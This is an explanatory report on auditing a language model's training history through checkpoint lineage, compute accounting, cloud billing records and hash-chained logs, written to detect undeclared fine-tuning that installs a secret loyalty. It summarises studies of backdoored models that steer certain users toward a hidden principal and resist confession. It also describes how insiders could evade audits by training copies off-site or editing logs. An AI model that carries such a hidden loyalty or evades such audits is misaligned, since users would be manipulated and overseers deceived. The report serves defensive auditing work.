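# Reconstructing an AI model's training history from code, logs and compute records

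## What a training history is and why an auditor would rebuild it

A large language model consists of a program and a very long list of numbers, called weights, on which nearly all of the model's behaviour depends. Training sets the weights. A model's training history is the full sequence of operations that changed its weights, together with the code, data and settings used in each. The company that trained the model (the developer) can give an outside party (the auditor) a declaration of that history. The auditor can then try to rebuild the history from what training left behind on the developer's machines, and compare the result with the declaration.

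An auditor might want to rebuild a model's training history for several reasons. The hardest case is when somebody may have given the model a hidden allegiance in a training stage that the declaration leaves out. Knowing what an ordinary history looks like helps explain why such a stage is hard to find.

### How a large model is made

Most developers keep the details of their models' training histories private. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, publishes the data, code, logs and intermediate versions of its Olmo models, so *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full example. The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion weights.

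Training begins with pretraining, in which the model processes an enormous amount of text, split into word fragments called tokens. After each batch, an algorithm called the optimiser adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the next token slightly better. Olmo 3 32B processed about 5.5 trillion tokens this way, over nine and a half days on 512 graphics processors (GPUs) and another 35 days on 1,024. Two short stages using the same method followed. Midtraining used 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and long-context extension used long documents so that the model could handle them.

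Post-training then turns a text predictor into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example conversations. In preference tuning, it is trained on pairs of answers to favour the better one; the Olmo team used direct preference optimisation (DPO). In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, an automatic check or judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. "Fine-tuning" alone means any further training of an existing model, and it is the obvious way to add a hidden behaviour.

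Throughout training, the program saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at one moment, sometimes with the optimiser's internal state. Staff need them to resume after a crash and to compare versions.

The actual work was messier than this sequence of stages. The Olmo team ran midtraining twice in parallel and merged the results into a single set of weights. For supervised fine-tuning, they tried four learning rates (the learning rate sets the size of each update to the weights) at the same time, on 256 GPUs each, for 36 hours. Pretraining crashed and resumed. The reinforcement learning runs lost at least a day to instability, and after the first release the team continued its best run for 21 more days on 224 GPUs to produce a new version, Olmo 3.1. An auditor going through the project's records would find far more jobs than stages, as well as merging, which produces new weights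 without any training. None of this is suspicious, but an undeclared fine-tuning run would look much like the other jobs in the records.

### The traces each stage leaves

A training run is a job on a shared cluster of machines, and it normally produces records even if nobody plans an audit. The version-control system keeps the exact version of the code. A configuration file sets the learning rate, the dataset, the starting checkpoint and the number of steps. The scheduler, the program that assigns machines to jobs, records who requested chips, how many they requested and how long the job held them. Storage systems can log which files the job read. The job itself reports metrics every few steps, such as the loss (a measure of prediction error), and writes checkpoints to disk. Since these records come from different systems, often with different administrators, an auditor can check one against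 another.

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) shows how specific such records can be. For this study, researchers restarted the training of a small Olmo 2 model from a public checkpoint and listed their settings stage by stage:

| Stage | Starting weights | Data | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midtraining | End of pretraining (step 1,907,359), with optimiser state | 576 files, in the order given by random seed 42 | Every 1,000 updates |
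| Supervised fine-tuning | End of midtraining | One named dataset, fixed version | Every 1,000 updates |
| Preference tuning | Final supervised model | One named dataset, fixed version | Every 500 updates |
| Reinforcement learning, two rounds | Final preference-tuned model, then the result of round one | One named dataset per round, fixed version | Every 200 steps |

The column of starting weights is the most useful one to an auditor. Each stage starts from the final weights of the stage before it, so the rows form a chain, called the checkpoint lineage, whose links an auditor can test. The researchers did a small version of this test by comparing four blocks of weights in their starting checkpoint with the same blocks in a separately published copy. The two matched to the last bit. A mismatch would have meant that one copy had changed or was mislabeled.

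Between checkpoints the record is much thinner. In *AI Integrity*, a policy report on tampering with AI systems, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) list what a thorough record might hold for every update: the weights before and after, the optimiser state, the settings, the loss, the random seeds and the batch of data. They concede that storage would become a bottleneck. One copy of Olmo 3 32B at two bytes per weight takes 64 gigabytes, and pretraining at about 8 million tokens per update took nearly 700,000 updates, so saving the weights alone after each one would fill more than 40 petabytes. The realistic alternative is to save checkpoints at intervals and keep whatever logs the tools write.

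### Secret loyalties and who might install one

Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, call a model secretly loyal when its outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor and nobody has disclosed this to the model's operators, auditors or users. That actor, called the principal, could be a hostile state, an executive at an AI company or some other powerful party. The term excludes loyalties that a developer states openly, for instance in a published specification of how its model should behave, and goals that a model picks up in training without anyone intending it.

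An observer may not be able to tell from behaviour alone which of these they are looking at. Kwon and colleagues mention a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. We cannot tell from its answers whether somebody trained it to do that, but records of its training might show it.

Banerjee and Aarne rate foreign intelligence services as the most likely attackers and insiders as moderately likely. Their reasons for taking insiders seriously bear directly on training records. Most post-training data is private, so poisoning it generally requires access from inside the company, and a person with that access can study the data filters and write examples that pass them. Junior researchers and engineers handle the training pipelines, datasets and weights every day, and their actions are less visible than an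 executive's. Executives can often override security controls and can present unusual access as a business need, and they may have influence over the internal review that would otherwise catch them. The report cites Enron, Theranos and the Volkswagen emissions fraud as precedents for what concentrated power without accountability can lead to.

### What audits of the finished model find

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) tested how much an auditor can learn by examining a model without its history. It used three versions of the open model Qwen-2.5, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights, each with a loyalty to one particular politician. When a user expressed extreme views that would benefit the politician if acted on, the model encouraged the user to act on them. It did so in about 70% of the test conversations designed to trigger the loyalty, and otherwise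 behaved like an ordinary assistant. When the same kind of conversation involved a different politician, the loyalty appeared at most once in a hundred trials.

The audits were "black-box", meaning that the auditor could send text to the model and read its replies but could not look at the weights. The researchers tested five levels of auditor knowledge. At level 1 the auditor knew only that models can have hidden objectives, and at level 2 that these can include secret loyalties. At level 3 the auditor also knew the condition that activates the loyalty, at level 4 the principal instead of the condition, and at level 5 both. At each level the researchers tried five techniques, with 30 replies per technique. These ranged from asking the model outright whom it served to writing the opening words of a confession and letting the model continue.

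At levels 1 to 3, every technique scored zero on every model. Once the auditor knew the principal, detection rates ranged from 0 to 17%, with the highest coming from blunt questioning of the 7-billion-weight model. Petri, an automated agent that makes up scenarios and holds conversations with its target, also could not reliably tell the loyal models from the untouched originals at the first three levels. Its results were unclear even at level 5. The loyal models showed the behaviour in 40 to 50% of Petri's conversations, while the untouched 1.5-billion-weight model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of them.

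These samples are small, so zero out of 30 is compatible with a true rate of around 11%, although the zeros recurred across all the models and techniques. The loyalty was also unusually narrow, which makes it easy to miss and perhaps less useful to a real attacker. Lamerton and Roger think a well-resourced attacker could build a loyalty that activates more reliably.

Reading the training data worked better. The researchers mixed the harmful examples into ordinary conversations at 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% of the data. They drew 100 conversations at random from each mixture and had another language model, the monitor, rate each one from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was as training data. Harmful examples made up 5 of the 7 conversations with the top rating at the highest concentration, 3 of 5 at the middle one and 1 of 3 at the lowest. These counts are tiny, and the monitor missed many harmful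 examples, since a sample of 100 at the highest concentration should contain about twelve and only five got the top rating. Its instructions mentioned neither loyalties nor politicians, so it had less information than a level 1 auditor. I find it striking that it still produced evidence that would justify an investigation.

That result holds only if the auditor has the harmful data. A developer who leaves the fine-tuning run out of the declaration will hand over a clean dataset, and the monitor will correctly find nothing wrong with it.

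Other audits of finished models have done better. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secret geopolitical loyalties, and had an AI investigator examine each one. The investigator named the behaviour in 35.5% of runs when it had ordinary chat access and ten guesses per run. With its best tool, which gives the model many varied pieces of text to continue, it named the behaviour in 58%. Success depended heavily on how the model was trained. With the same tool, the investigator succeeded in 87% of runs on some models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, but the tool's advantage largely disappeared on models that had learned from demonstrations and then received the tougher of two kinds of training against confessing. So even an auditor who relies on testing the model would benefit from knowing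 how it was trained.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer test that goes beyond conversation. The auditor briefly trains the suspect model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour, letting only a small share of the trainable weights change, usually 3 to 25%. A model that already has the behaviour, even if hidden, picks it up more readily. In one open model known to pretend at times that it had run code, changing 5% of the trainable weights recovered 64% of the effect of changing them all, compared with 0% for two behaviours that an earlier search had not found in it. The auditor doesn't need to know what triggers the behaviour, but does need a fair guess at what it is. For a loyalty, that probably means guessing the principal. The researchers have not yet compared the method with others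 in a realistic audit. It works best with a comparison model that lacks the behaviour, and a checkpoint from before the suspected stage would be a natural choice.

All these methods search a space of possible behaviours. Lamerton and Roger point out that an auditor could in principle try every plausible principal with every plausible activation condition, but that this becomes impractical even for a moderately broad list. Examining the training process avoids that search, because whoever installed the loyalty had to run code on some machine, feed it data and save the resulting weights, whoever the principal was.

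### Is each step true, and is the list complete?

A declaration may list a training step that did not happen as described, or leave out a step that took place.

A developer can describe its training incorrectly without lying. OpenAI built a system to scan its past reinforcement learning runs and found that some of them had accidentally graded the models' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* notes that Anthropic had made a similar mistake, which exposed the chains of thought of three models in 8% of training episodes. Before the scan, an honest declaration from OpenAI would have been wrong on this point, but the records of its finished runs were good enough to correct it.

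If an auditor could verify every step of a declared training history exactly, the auditor would also know that the history was complete. This would require confirming that each step turns its starting weights into its final weights, and that the steps form an unbroken chain from the random initial weights to the model that customers use. Any undeclared fine-tuning of that model would then break the chain.

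In practice, an auditor can repeat only some of the steps, because repeating all of them would take about as much computation as the original training. The same run can also give slightly different numbers the second time, so the auditor has to accept small discrepancies, and these might hide a small alteration. The chain also covers only one model, while developers increasingly train on text that other models wrote. Banerjee and Aarne warn that a compromised model could pass a loyalty to its successors through such text. The missing step may therefore be in a different model's history.

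Showing that the history is complete thus requires separate evidence, such as an account of everything the developer's chips did during the period. This is the main difficulty, because the implants described in published research needed very little training compared with the uncertainty in a large developer's accounts of its chip use.

### A rogue employee or the leadership

How far an auditor can trust these records depends on who might have tampered with them. If the suspect is a single employee, the company wants the truth found. It can give the auditor access to every system, and its other staff can explain unusual jobs and missing files. The employee can alter only what their permissions allow, so they might be able to edit a configuration file or delete a checkpoint but not change the scheduler's log or the storage provider's bill.

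The auditor loses those advantages if the suspects run the company. Leaders can choose which clusters and accounts to disclose, tell administrators to change logs, and offer an innocent explanation for whatever evidence remains. An executive who acts alone is between the two cases, with the authority to override controls but with colleagues who may not be involved.

Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) sorts companies' defences into three plans. Under Plan A, a company audits the finished model, prevents anyone from swapping the weights or the prompt of a widely deployed model, and tracks all training data in a way that resists tampering. Plan B omits the data tracking. Plan C includes only the audit, and the author suspected in January 2026 that frontier companies were at this level. Under Plan C, an attacker could fine-tune a separate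 copy that no one audits and deploy it in place of the approved model.

Plan A would greatly hinder a rogue employee. It offers less protection against a leadership that runs the tracking system and can leave a job out of it. In that case, the auditor needs records that the leadership cannot secretly edit, or a way to lock the records before anyone knows which ones the auditor will check.

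## Which computers, accounts and models the audit must cover

The audit boundary is the set of computers, accounts, models and dates whose records the audit covers. An auditor can lock or cross-check only the records inside it. Someone has to set the boundary before any checking starts, and if the developer sets it, a dishonest developer can exclude an undeclared training run.

### What the boundary has to enclose

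The audit should cover every computer that could have trained one of the developer's models, whether the developer owns it, rents it or has a partner run it. It should consider accounts separately, because one data centre serves many customers and one person can rent machines under several names. Complete records for a company's official account don't show what another account did on other machines in the same data centre.

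Model versions are easy to undercount. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for independent audits of leading AI companies, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) list what a developer may hold besides its best-known product: intermediate checkpoints, post-training variants, internal research models, preview builds for partners, versions fine-tuned for particular customers, and custom weights moved to a customer's own data centre. They use the term "portfolio blindness" for auditing the most visible or best-behaved system and treating it as representative. The neglected versions also matter in a training history because any of them can become the starting point for a later model.

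The audit period should run from the model's random initial weights to the copy that customers use today. An audit of Olmo 3 that ended at its first release would have missed the extra training that produced Olmo 3.1. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to expire once the assumptions behind them stop holding. They also want auditors to confirm that the model examined is the one the company deploys.

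An auditor could explain every job run on a company's declared cluster in a year and still miss training done elsewhere. If somebody copied the weights to a rented machine in March and fine-tuned the copy there, the cluster's job records would look the same as if nobody had. Those records support only the conclusion that nobody ran an undeclared job on that cluster that year. The auditor might find traces in the company's own systems of the copy leaving or the altered weights coming back, but only if the audit covers file transfers as well as jobs.

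### Boundary mismatch and unannounced runs

Brundage and colleagues describe a related error that they call boundary mismatch. A company may protect its public interface well, with authentication, rate limits and monitoring for abuse, while leaving its training machines, weight storage, experiment tracking or code repositories less protected. An auditor who examines only the interface will be reassured, even though someone who wants to implant a loyalty would target the training systems directly.

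They also warn that a company's unannounced major training runs may contribute disproportionately to its risk, and that auditors will not know about them by default. They propose that auditors examine how much computing hardware the company has and how the company uses it. A company that can't account for its own compute may have a poor grasp of its own activities, or may be trying to mislead the auditor.

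How much an audit can find depends on its depth. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, and in January 2026 they estimated when each could be ready:

| Level | Duration | Undisclosed training runs | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months | Cannot detect them | Already possible |
| 2 (moderate) | Months at least | Cannot detect them | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
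| 3 (high) | Several years | Can detect major ones, given adequate compute accounting | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4 (very high) | Continuous | Can detect even relatively small ones | Possibly late 2027 |

The last two dates depended on significant investment beginning soon. A fine-tuning run that trains a loyalty into a model is small, so only the fourth level would be likely to detect it. Brundage and colleagues considered that level infeasible when they wrote.

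### Known and hidden data centres

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) ask how states could check each other's compliance with rules on large-scale AI. They divide the search for undeclared computing into two tasks. The auditor must account for all use of known data centres and establish that there are no hidden ones, including clusters hidden inside known buildings.

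An auditor accounting for a known site starts with a building, a number of chips and a period, and works out what the chips did, but has no such starting point when searching for hidden sites. Baker and colleagues point out that a violator will choose the route least likely to be caught, so the whole system is only about as strong as its weakest task. If an auditor would catch 95% of hidden runs at known sites but only 5% of those elsewhere, a well-informed violator will train elsewhere and face a roughly 5% chance of being caught.

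The chance of finding a hidden site depends heavily on its size. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates the size at which detection starts to fail, measured in H100-equivalents (the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip). A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that satellites can usually spot. One image classifier cited in the paper recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that level. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or a supermarket. At 100, the whole facility fits in a 12-metre container and has no distinctive outward sign.

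These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that disguising a data centre as an ordinary industrial building would be easier than hiding one under the sea or in a mine, because equipment can arrive in normal shipments and staff can come and go without attracting notice.

Each of the Olmo team's supervised fine-tuning trials took about 9,200 GPU-hours. A hundred similar chips could do the same work in under four days, so the container would be enough. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to the use of thousands of chips over several months and do not claim to detect anything this small. They note that builders, suppliers, maintenance workers or finance staff might report a hidden data centre. A rented machine may involve only one person with a payment card, so there may be nobody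 else to report it.

### Testing the boundary on hard cases

The audit should therefore cover any machine that held a copy of the developer's weights, or that trained weights later used in one of the developer's models, regardless of who owned or paid for the machine. Under this rule, some cases remain difficult in practice.

A contractor that fine-tunes a model for the developer holds the weights on its own cluster, so the audit must cover that cluster. The contractor's job logs and invoices are useful partly because a different firm wrote them. The auditor should also look beyond the commissioned job, because *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) counts contractors with privileged access among the insiders who might steal internal models or maliciously modify them.

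To find subsidiaries, an auditor has to search ownership records. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) suggests that chip exporters collect each high-risk customer's parent companies, ultimate owners, shareholdings, directors and top executives. An auditor could use the same information to start from the developer and its leaders and look for firms they control. That would find subsidiaries, and perhaps a company that the chief executive owns privately, but it might still miss a well-constructed front company.

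A cloud account that an executive pays for personally is much harder to find. The 9,200 GPU-hours above would cost about $18,000 at two dollars per chip-hour, the H100 price that Baker and colleagues use in one of their calculations, and the payment wouldn't appear in the company's books. Banerjee and Aarne think executives could face unprecedented temptation to subvert a model after a sudden jump in its capabilities, so an auditor should take the case seriously. The audit must cover the rented machines because they held the weights, but the auditor has no list that includes them. The best lead would probably be a record of the weights leaving company storage.

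Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a developer's products should also cover models used only by its own staff, since a model can cause harm without any external release. An internal model that writes code or training text may also influence every later product. Its weights are a tempting target, and even leading developers have acknowledged that they cannot yet defend against sophisticated insiders, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*.

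In the last case, somebody takes a copy of the weights out of the company, fine-tunes it elsewhere and brings it back to replace the original. Every chip-hour at the company's own sites then has an innocent explanation, and the only events inside the company are the two file transfers and the replacement.

### Should the boundary follow the weights?

Someone can copy a model's weights to a rented computer, alter them there and copy them back. This is the best argument for defining the audit's scope by the weights instead of the machines, and for recording every time weights leave or enter. The auditor would then not need to find the rented computer, because an altered copy can affect the company's customers only if somebody puts it into service, and at that point the auditor can ask which declared run produced it.

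Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe a way to record the crossings. Devices on every wire between a data centre and the outside world compute a hash of the traffic, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. The auditor receives the hashes with their times, and the developer keeps the data. Later the auditor picks some hashes and requires the developer to submit the matching data to a secure facility, which checks it without showing it to the auditor. If the developer has misreported a fraction *p* of the records, *k* random checks will find at least one false record with probability

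1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With 3,200 checks, the auditor has a 96% chance of detecting misreporting of 0.1% of records.

Stolen weights could make up a much smaller fraction than that. A link of 100 gigabits per second, a typical speed at the edge of a data centre, can carry the 64 gigabytes of Olmo 3 32B in about five seconds. If the link is busy all day, the copy makes up roughly 0.006% of that day's traffic. Assuming records of equal size, 3,200 random checks would have only about a 17% chance of finding any part of the copy. Checking large transfers first would help, though a careful thief could split the file.

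Weights are also easy to move without a network. Baker and colleagues recommend tracking compute partly because data and algorithms take up so little space. Weights do too, since sixty-four gigabytes fits on a memory stick. Cankaya and colleagues assume that someone else physically monitors the site, and they do not cover undeclared computers elsewhere. Their design also does not prevent people from hiding information in the free-form inputs they send to a model. It may therefore be easier to smuggle in altered weights than to smuggle out the originals.

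Recording transfers across the boundary leaves other gaps. It misses an undeclared run on a declared machine, because nothing crosses the boundary. It can also miss a loyalty trained into a copy outside, which can return through training text the altered model wrote, without any weights coming back. The recording must also have begun before the copy left, and legitimate transfers, such as those to customers' data centres, will make a theft somewhat harder to spot.

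On balance, the auditor needs both boundaries. They should use the movements of the weights to decide which machines to include, then account for everything those machines did. If the auditor can closely check only one transfer of weights, it should be the transfer into service. The auditor can compare the hash of the weights that customers use with the hashes of declared checkpoints, and treat any mismatch as an undeclared step until the developer explains it. This detects altered weights however they got in, provided the auditor can inspect the serving machines and the declared checkpoints are genuine.

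### Cloud records that the developer did not write

When a developer rents its machines, the cloud provider keeps its own account of what it supplied. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim and colleagues, compares the records that providers can draw on:

| Record | What it can show | How a customer might defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity: name, address, payment card, IP address | Who rented the machines | Fake much of the information |
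| Billing: hardware type and hours | How much capacity the customer had | Very difficult or impossible to alter |
| Cluster measurements: power, network traffic | Roughly what kind of work ran | Disguise the work, probably at a cost in speed |
| Code, data and training settings | Exactly what ran | Providers do not normally collect these |

Providers also meter data entering and leaving a cluster, and sometimes charge for it, so the auditor has a second chance to notice a copy of the weights being transferred.

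Avellar and Grunewald turn such records into a procedure they call a compute provisioning audit. They designed it for possible future limits on how much computing foreign cloud companies may sell, but it suits a training audit as well. The provider gathers its allocation logs and its billing or usage records for each customer, and then calculates for each job:

compute (FLOP) = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of accelerators

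FLOP here means the number of arithmetic operations, and utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the work achieves. The provider adds up each customer's jobs, checks the total against the accelerator-hours it billed, and reports twice a year to the government or an accredited auditor.

If 256 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second (about that of an H100), run for 36 hours, they perform about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP at 40% utilisation and 1.0 × 10^22 at 30%. A provider that can't measure utilisation has to assume a value or infer one from power use, and its compute estimate depends on that value. The bill is for 9,216 accelerator-hours in either case. Billed hours are therefore the better starting point for checking whether a declaration leaves something out, and the auditor can compare them with the developer's own job records.

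However, a secret job may add nothing to the bill if it runs on a reserved machine that would otherwise sit idle. Customers reserve these machines for days or months, whereas they pay for on-demand machines by the second or the hour, so a secret job on an on-demand machine adds to the bill. To notice a secret job on an otherwise idle reserved machine, the auditor would need the provider's measurements of activity.

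Avellar and Grunewald suggest auditing only customers whose use exceeds some threshold. This makes sense for their purpose but would exempt a small personal account. Customers can also spread work across several providers, so the providers would have to share information, as banks do to detect fraud. As of July 2026, US export rules did not directly regulate cloud access. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method's effectiveness as medium and concede that most of their methods rely partly on documents that the exporter or chip owner could falsify.

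This assumes that the provider is independent. Many AI developers run their own data centres, and *Governing Through the Cloud* warns that in those cases the developer and the provider are essentially the same entity and may collude. For those sites, the chip seller is a better source. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that national authorities collect several years of sales records from chip makers, distributors and server builders, and compare them with the clusters that companies declare. A company that bought 50,000 chips and declared 45,000 would have to account for the other 5,000.

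Sales records show what a company bought, but an inspector still has to confirm that the chips are where the company says they are. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment alleging that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro schemed to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the defendants set out non-working replicas with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers in place of servers that had already left, and one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to test whether the equipment works as well as read its labels.

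## What makes a log trustworthy evidence

Suppose a scheduler's log records that a fine-tuning job used 256 chips for 36 hours. Before relying on that entry, an auditor needs to know whether it was accurate when written, whether anyone has changed it since, and whether the log omits other jobs. Evidence that answers one of these questions may not help answer the others.

| Property | How a log could lack it | What can help establish it |
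|---|---|---|
| Unaltered since it was written | An engineer edits the dataset name a month later | Hashes held by an outside party, write-once storage |
| True when written | The training script reports one dataset and reads another | Re-running the step, hardware attestation, a second record from an independent system |
| Nothing missing | A job runs on a machine where nobody switched on logging | Matching against other systems' records, accounting for all the compute |

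Most published tools protect a log against later changes. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) points out that anyone with access can remove, edit or regenerate ordinary logs after training without leaving a sign of it. But a well-protected log can still be inaccurate. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a training ledger that links the documents used in each step to a fingerprint of the resulting weights, and acknowledges that an intact ledger does not show that the training was done correctly.

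### How a hash exposes a changed entry

Hashes can protect a log as well as record a data centre's traffic. The widely used hash function SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same fingerprint. An auditor who holds a log's hash can therefore detect any later change to the log without having seen the original.

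For a log that keeps growing, the developer can use a hash chain. Each new fingerprint is computed from the new entry and the previous fingerprint, so it depends on every earlier entry too. A toy hash could multiply the previous fingerprint by 7, add the job's GPU-hours and keep the last three digits, starting from a fingerprint of zero. The log below has four jobs. The third is an undeclared fine-tuning run of 384 GPU-hours, and somebody later edits its entry to look like a 24-hour evaluation.

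| Entry | GPU-hours | Fingerprint | GPU-hours after the edit | Recomputed fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 640 | 640 | 640 | 640 |
| 2 | 256 | 736 | 256 | 736 |
| 3 | 384 | 536 | 24 | 176 |
| 4 | 128 | 880 | 128 | 360 |

For entry 3, 7 × 736 + 384 = 5,536, which leaves a remainder of 536. After the edit, the sum is 5,176 and the remainder is 176. This difference changes the result for entry 4 too, although nobody edited that entry. If the auditor received 880 when the log closed, the edited log will fail the check.

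The edited column is also a valid chain. A developer who holds the only copy of the final fingerprint can recompute everything from entry 3 onwards without anyone noticing. The chain therefore protects the log only if the original final fingerprint, 880, is kept somewhere the editor cannot reach. Even then, the toy hash is easy to defeat, because changing entry 4 to 648 GPU-hours brings the final fingerprint back to 880. No known method can find such a compensating change for SHA-256.

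A Merkle tree combines fingerprints in pairs instead of in sequence. The developer hashes every entry, then hashes those fingerprints two at a time, and repeats until only one, the root, remains. With the same toy rule, and each job's GPU-hours as its own fingerprint, entries 1 and 2 combine to 736 and entries 3 and 4 combine to 816. Those two combine to a root of 968, which changes to 448 after the edit.

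The tree lets the developer prove that one entry belongs to the log without revealing the rest. To check entry 3, the auditor needs only that entry, the fingerprint of entry 4 and the number 736. In a log of a million entries, about twenty fingerprints are enough. If entries are short, an auditor could guess what a hidden one contains and hash each guess until one matched. To prevent this, *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a system for checking fine-tuning that a client has outsourced, adds a random 256-bit number to each record before hashing it.

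A digital signature shows who vouched for a record, but not whether the record is true. The signer uses a secret key to compute the signature from the record's hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. An engineer without the secret key can't replace a signed log with a new, validly signed one. The developer can, but an auditor who obtained both versions could prove that the developer had issued two accounts.

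### What a chain can reveal about missing entries

Deleting an entry from a sealed chain breaks it just as editing one does. A job that nobody logged leaves no gap at all.

A stronger design puts the model's state into the chain. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) proposes a log in which every entry contains fingerprints of the weights and optimiser state before and after one update. The fingerprints after each update must match those before the next. If somebody trains the model further between two logged updates, the fingerprints will normally stop matching. This protects the logged sequence for one model but can't reveal unlogged training of a copy.

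A log also leaves out whatever happened before its first entry. Xia and colleagues note that a valid hash does not certify the history before a checkpoint. If somebody installed a loyalty in the model before the first sealed checkpoint, every later entry could be unaltered and true without recording it.

### Sealing before the auditor chooses

An auditor who can't check every record has to sample. Sealing means the developer hands over the final fingerprints before learning which records the auditor will check. A developer who learns this first can make those records accurate and leave false ones among the rest.

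Xia and colleagues calculate that if 10 of 200 training steps would fail a check, an auditor who checks 10 steps at random has about a 41% chance of finding at least one of them. If the developer knows which steps will be checked before running and recording the training, the chance drops to zero.

Their protocol also prevents the auditor from steering the selection. The parties agree on the sampling rule before training. The company training the model hashes each step into a chain as it goes, and at the end submits the last link and a Merkle root, which the auditor acknowledges. The auditor selects the steps only after this, by combining the last link with the next number from drand, a public service that issues random numbers at regular intervals. Both sides have to trust that enough of drand's operators are honest. The working prototype used locally generated random numbers instead of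 drand's.

Checks made during training can leak information. In the system described in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), the client verifies sampled parts of a training run inside a secure processor. If the client starts before training ends, the company doing the training may be able to observe when the processor is active and infer how often the client checks and which parts it favours. The paper proposes waiting until the company has submitted every fingerprint or, failing that, continually changing the sampling pattern.

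An audit of a whole AI company could last for years, so waiting until the end is unrealistic. A reasonable compromise would be to seal the logs every day and sample only from days already sealed. Frequent sealing also leaves less time to fabricate entries. If the developer seals a log once a month, someone could have written any of its entries at any point in that month.

Sealing records doesn't stop a developer from deleting them. The auditor would then have a hash but no file to compare it with, so the audit rules should count a missing file as a failed check.

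### The cost of saving every step

The earlier estimate of more than 40 petabytes for Olmo 3 32B covered only the weights. Banerjee and Aarne's full record would also hold the optimiser state and the gradients (the directions in which to adjust the weights). A program can't properly resume training without the optimiser state, and *DataStates-LLM* (2026) finds that this state makes up most of a checkpoint. *FastPersist* (2024) puts a typical checkpoint at 14 bytes per weight, with 2 for the weight itself and 12 for the state of Adam, a standard optimiser. Gradients add 2 bytes per weight, which brings the total to 16.

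For a model with a trillion parameters, the sums are:

10^12 parameters × 16 bytes = 16 terabytes per checkpoint

16 terabytes × 100,000 updates = 1.6 exabytes

If each update took 20 seconds, the cluster would have to write 800 gigabytes every second for more than three weeks. Banerjee and Aarne call for research into a scalable alternative. At this size, their full list is better read as an ideal than as something a developer could adopt.

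The obvious way to reduce storage is to save the full state rarely and hash it often. One checkpoint every 1,000 updates would take 1.6 petabytes, while a 32-byte hash for each of the 100,000 updates would take 3.2 megabytes. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) did this in *OPEN-1B* for a model with 1.6 billion parameters, hashing the data, weights, optimiser state and gradients at each of roughly 85,000 steps and releasing a full checkpoint every 100 steps.

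Hashing took about 6 seconds per step. That was 5% of the running time on one eight-GPU machine but 21% on six such machines, because adding machines shortened the rest of each step but not the hashing. Donaghy and colleagues hashed on the host machines and expect that hashing on the GPUs would nearly eliminate the added time.

Liu and Sharma fingerprint the weights with a method that takes less computation. They multiply each weight matrix by a fixed random matrix with far fewer columns, then hash the product. A change that leaves the product the same must alter more weights in each affected matrix row than the random matrix has columns, so nobody can hide a change to just a few weights. Someone might still design a change to many weights that the fingerprint misses, and the system relies on occasional re-running to catch it. On a model with 2 billion parameters, recording made training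 at most 19% slower and used at most 11% more memory.

Because a hash can confirm a saved state but can't recreate it, an auditor checking an update between two checkpoints has to recompute it from the earlier one. An ordinary hash will then match only if the recomputed result is identical to the original, bit for bit. Where that isn't possible, the auditor needs more checkpoints. It would make sense to concentrate them in post-training, where the runs are short and a loyalty is easiest to add. Saving a 2,000-update stage of the trillion-parameter model every 50 updates would take 640 terabytes.

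### Storage, outside copies and approvals

Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping training data in write-once storage, such as drives on which a file can't be changed once written, and re-hashing it regularly. Such drives would also suit logs. They stop an engineer from quietly changing an entry later, but not from writing a false one to begin with. Somebody who controls the machine room could also replace the whole drive with one containing a different history.

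A fingerprint held outside the company would expose the replacement. The auditor could hold it, or the developer could publish it. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* puts fingerprints (Merkle roots) on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, and keeps the logs private. When a fingerprint is public, everyone sees the same version and no single holder has to be trustworthy. A full copy of the log held elsewhere gives more protection because it survives if the developer deletes the original. Whether it holds a fingerprint or a full copy, the outside party has only what the developer sent.

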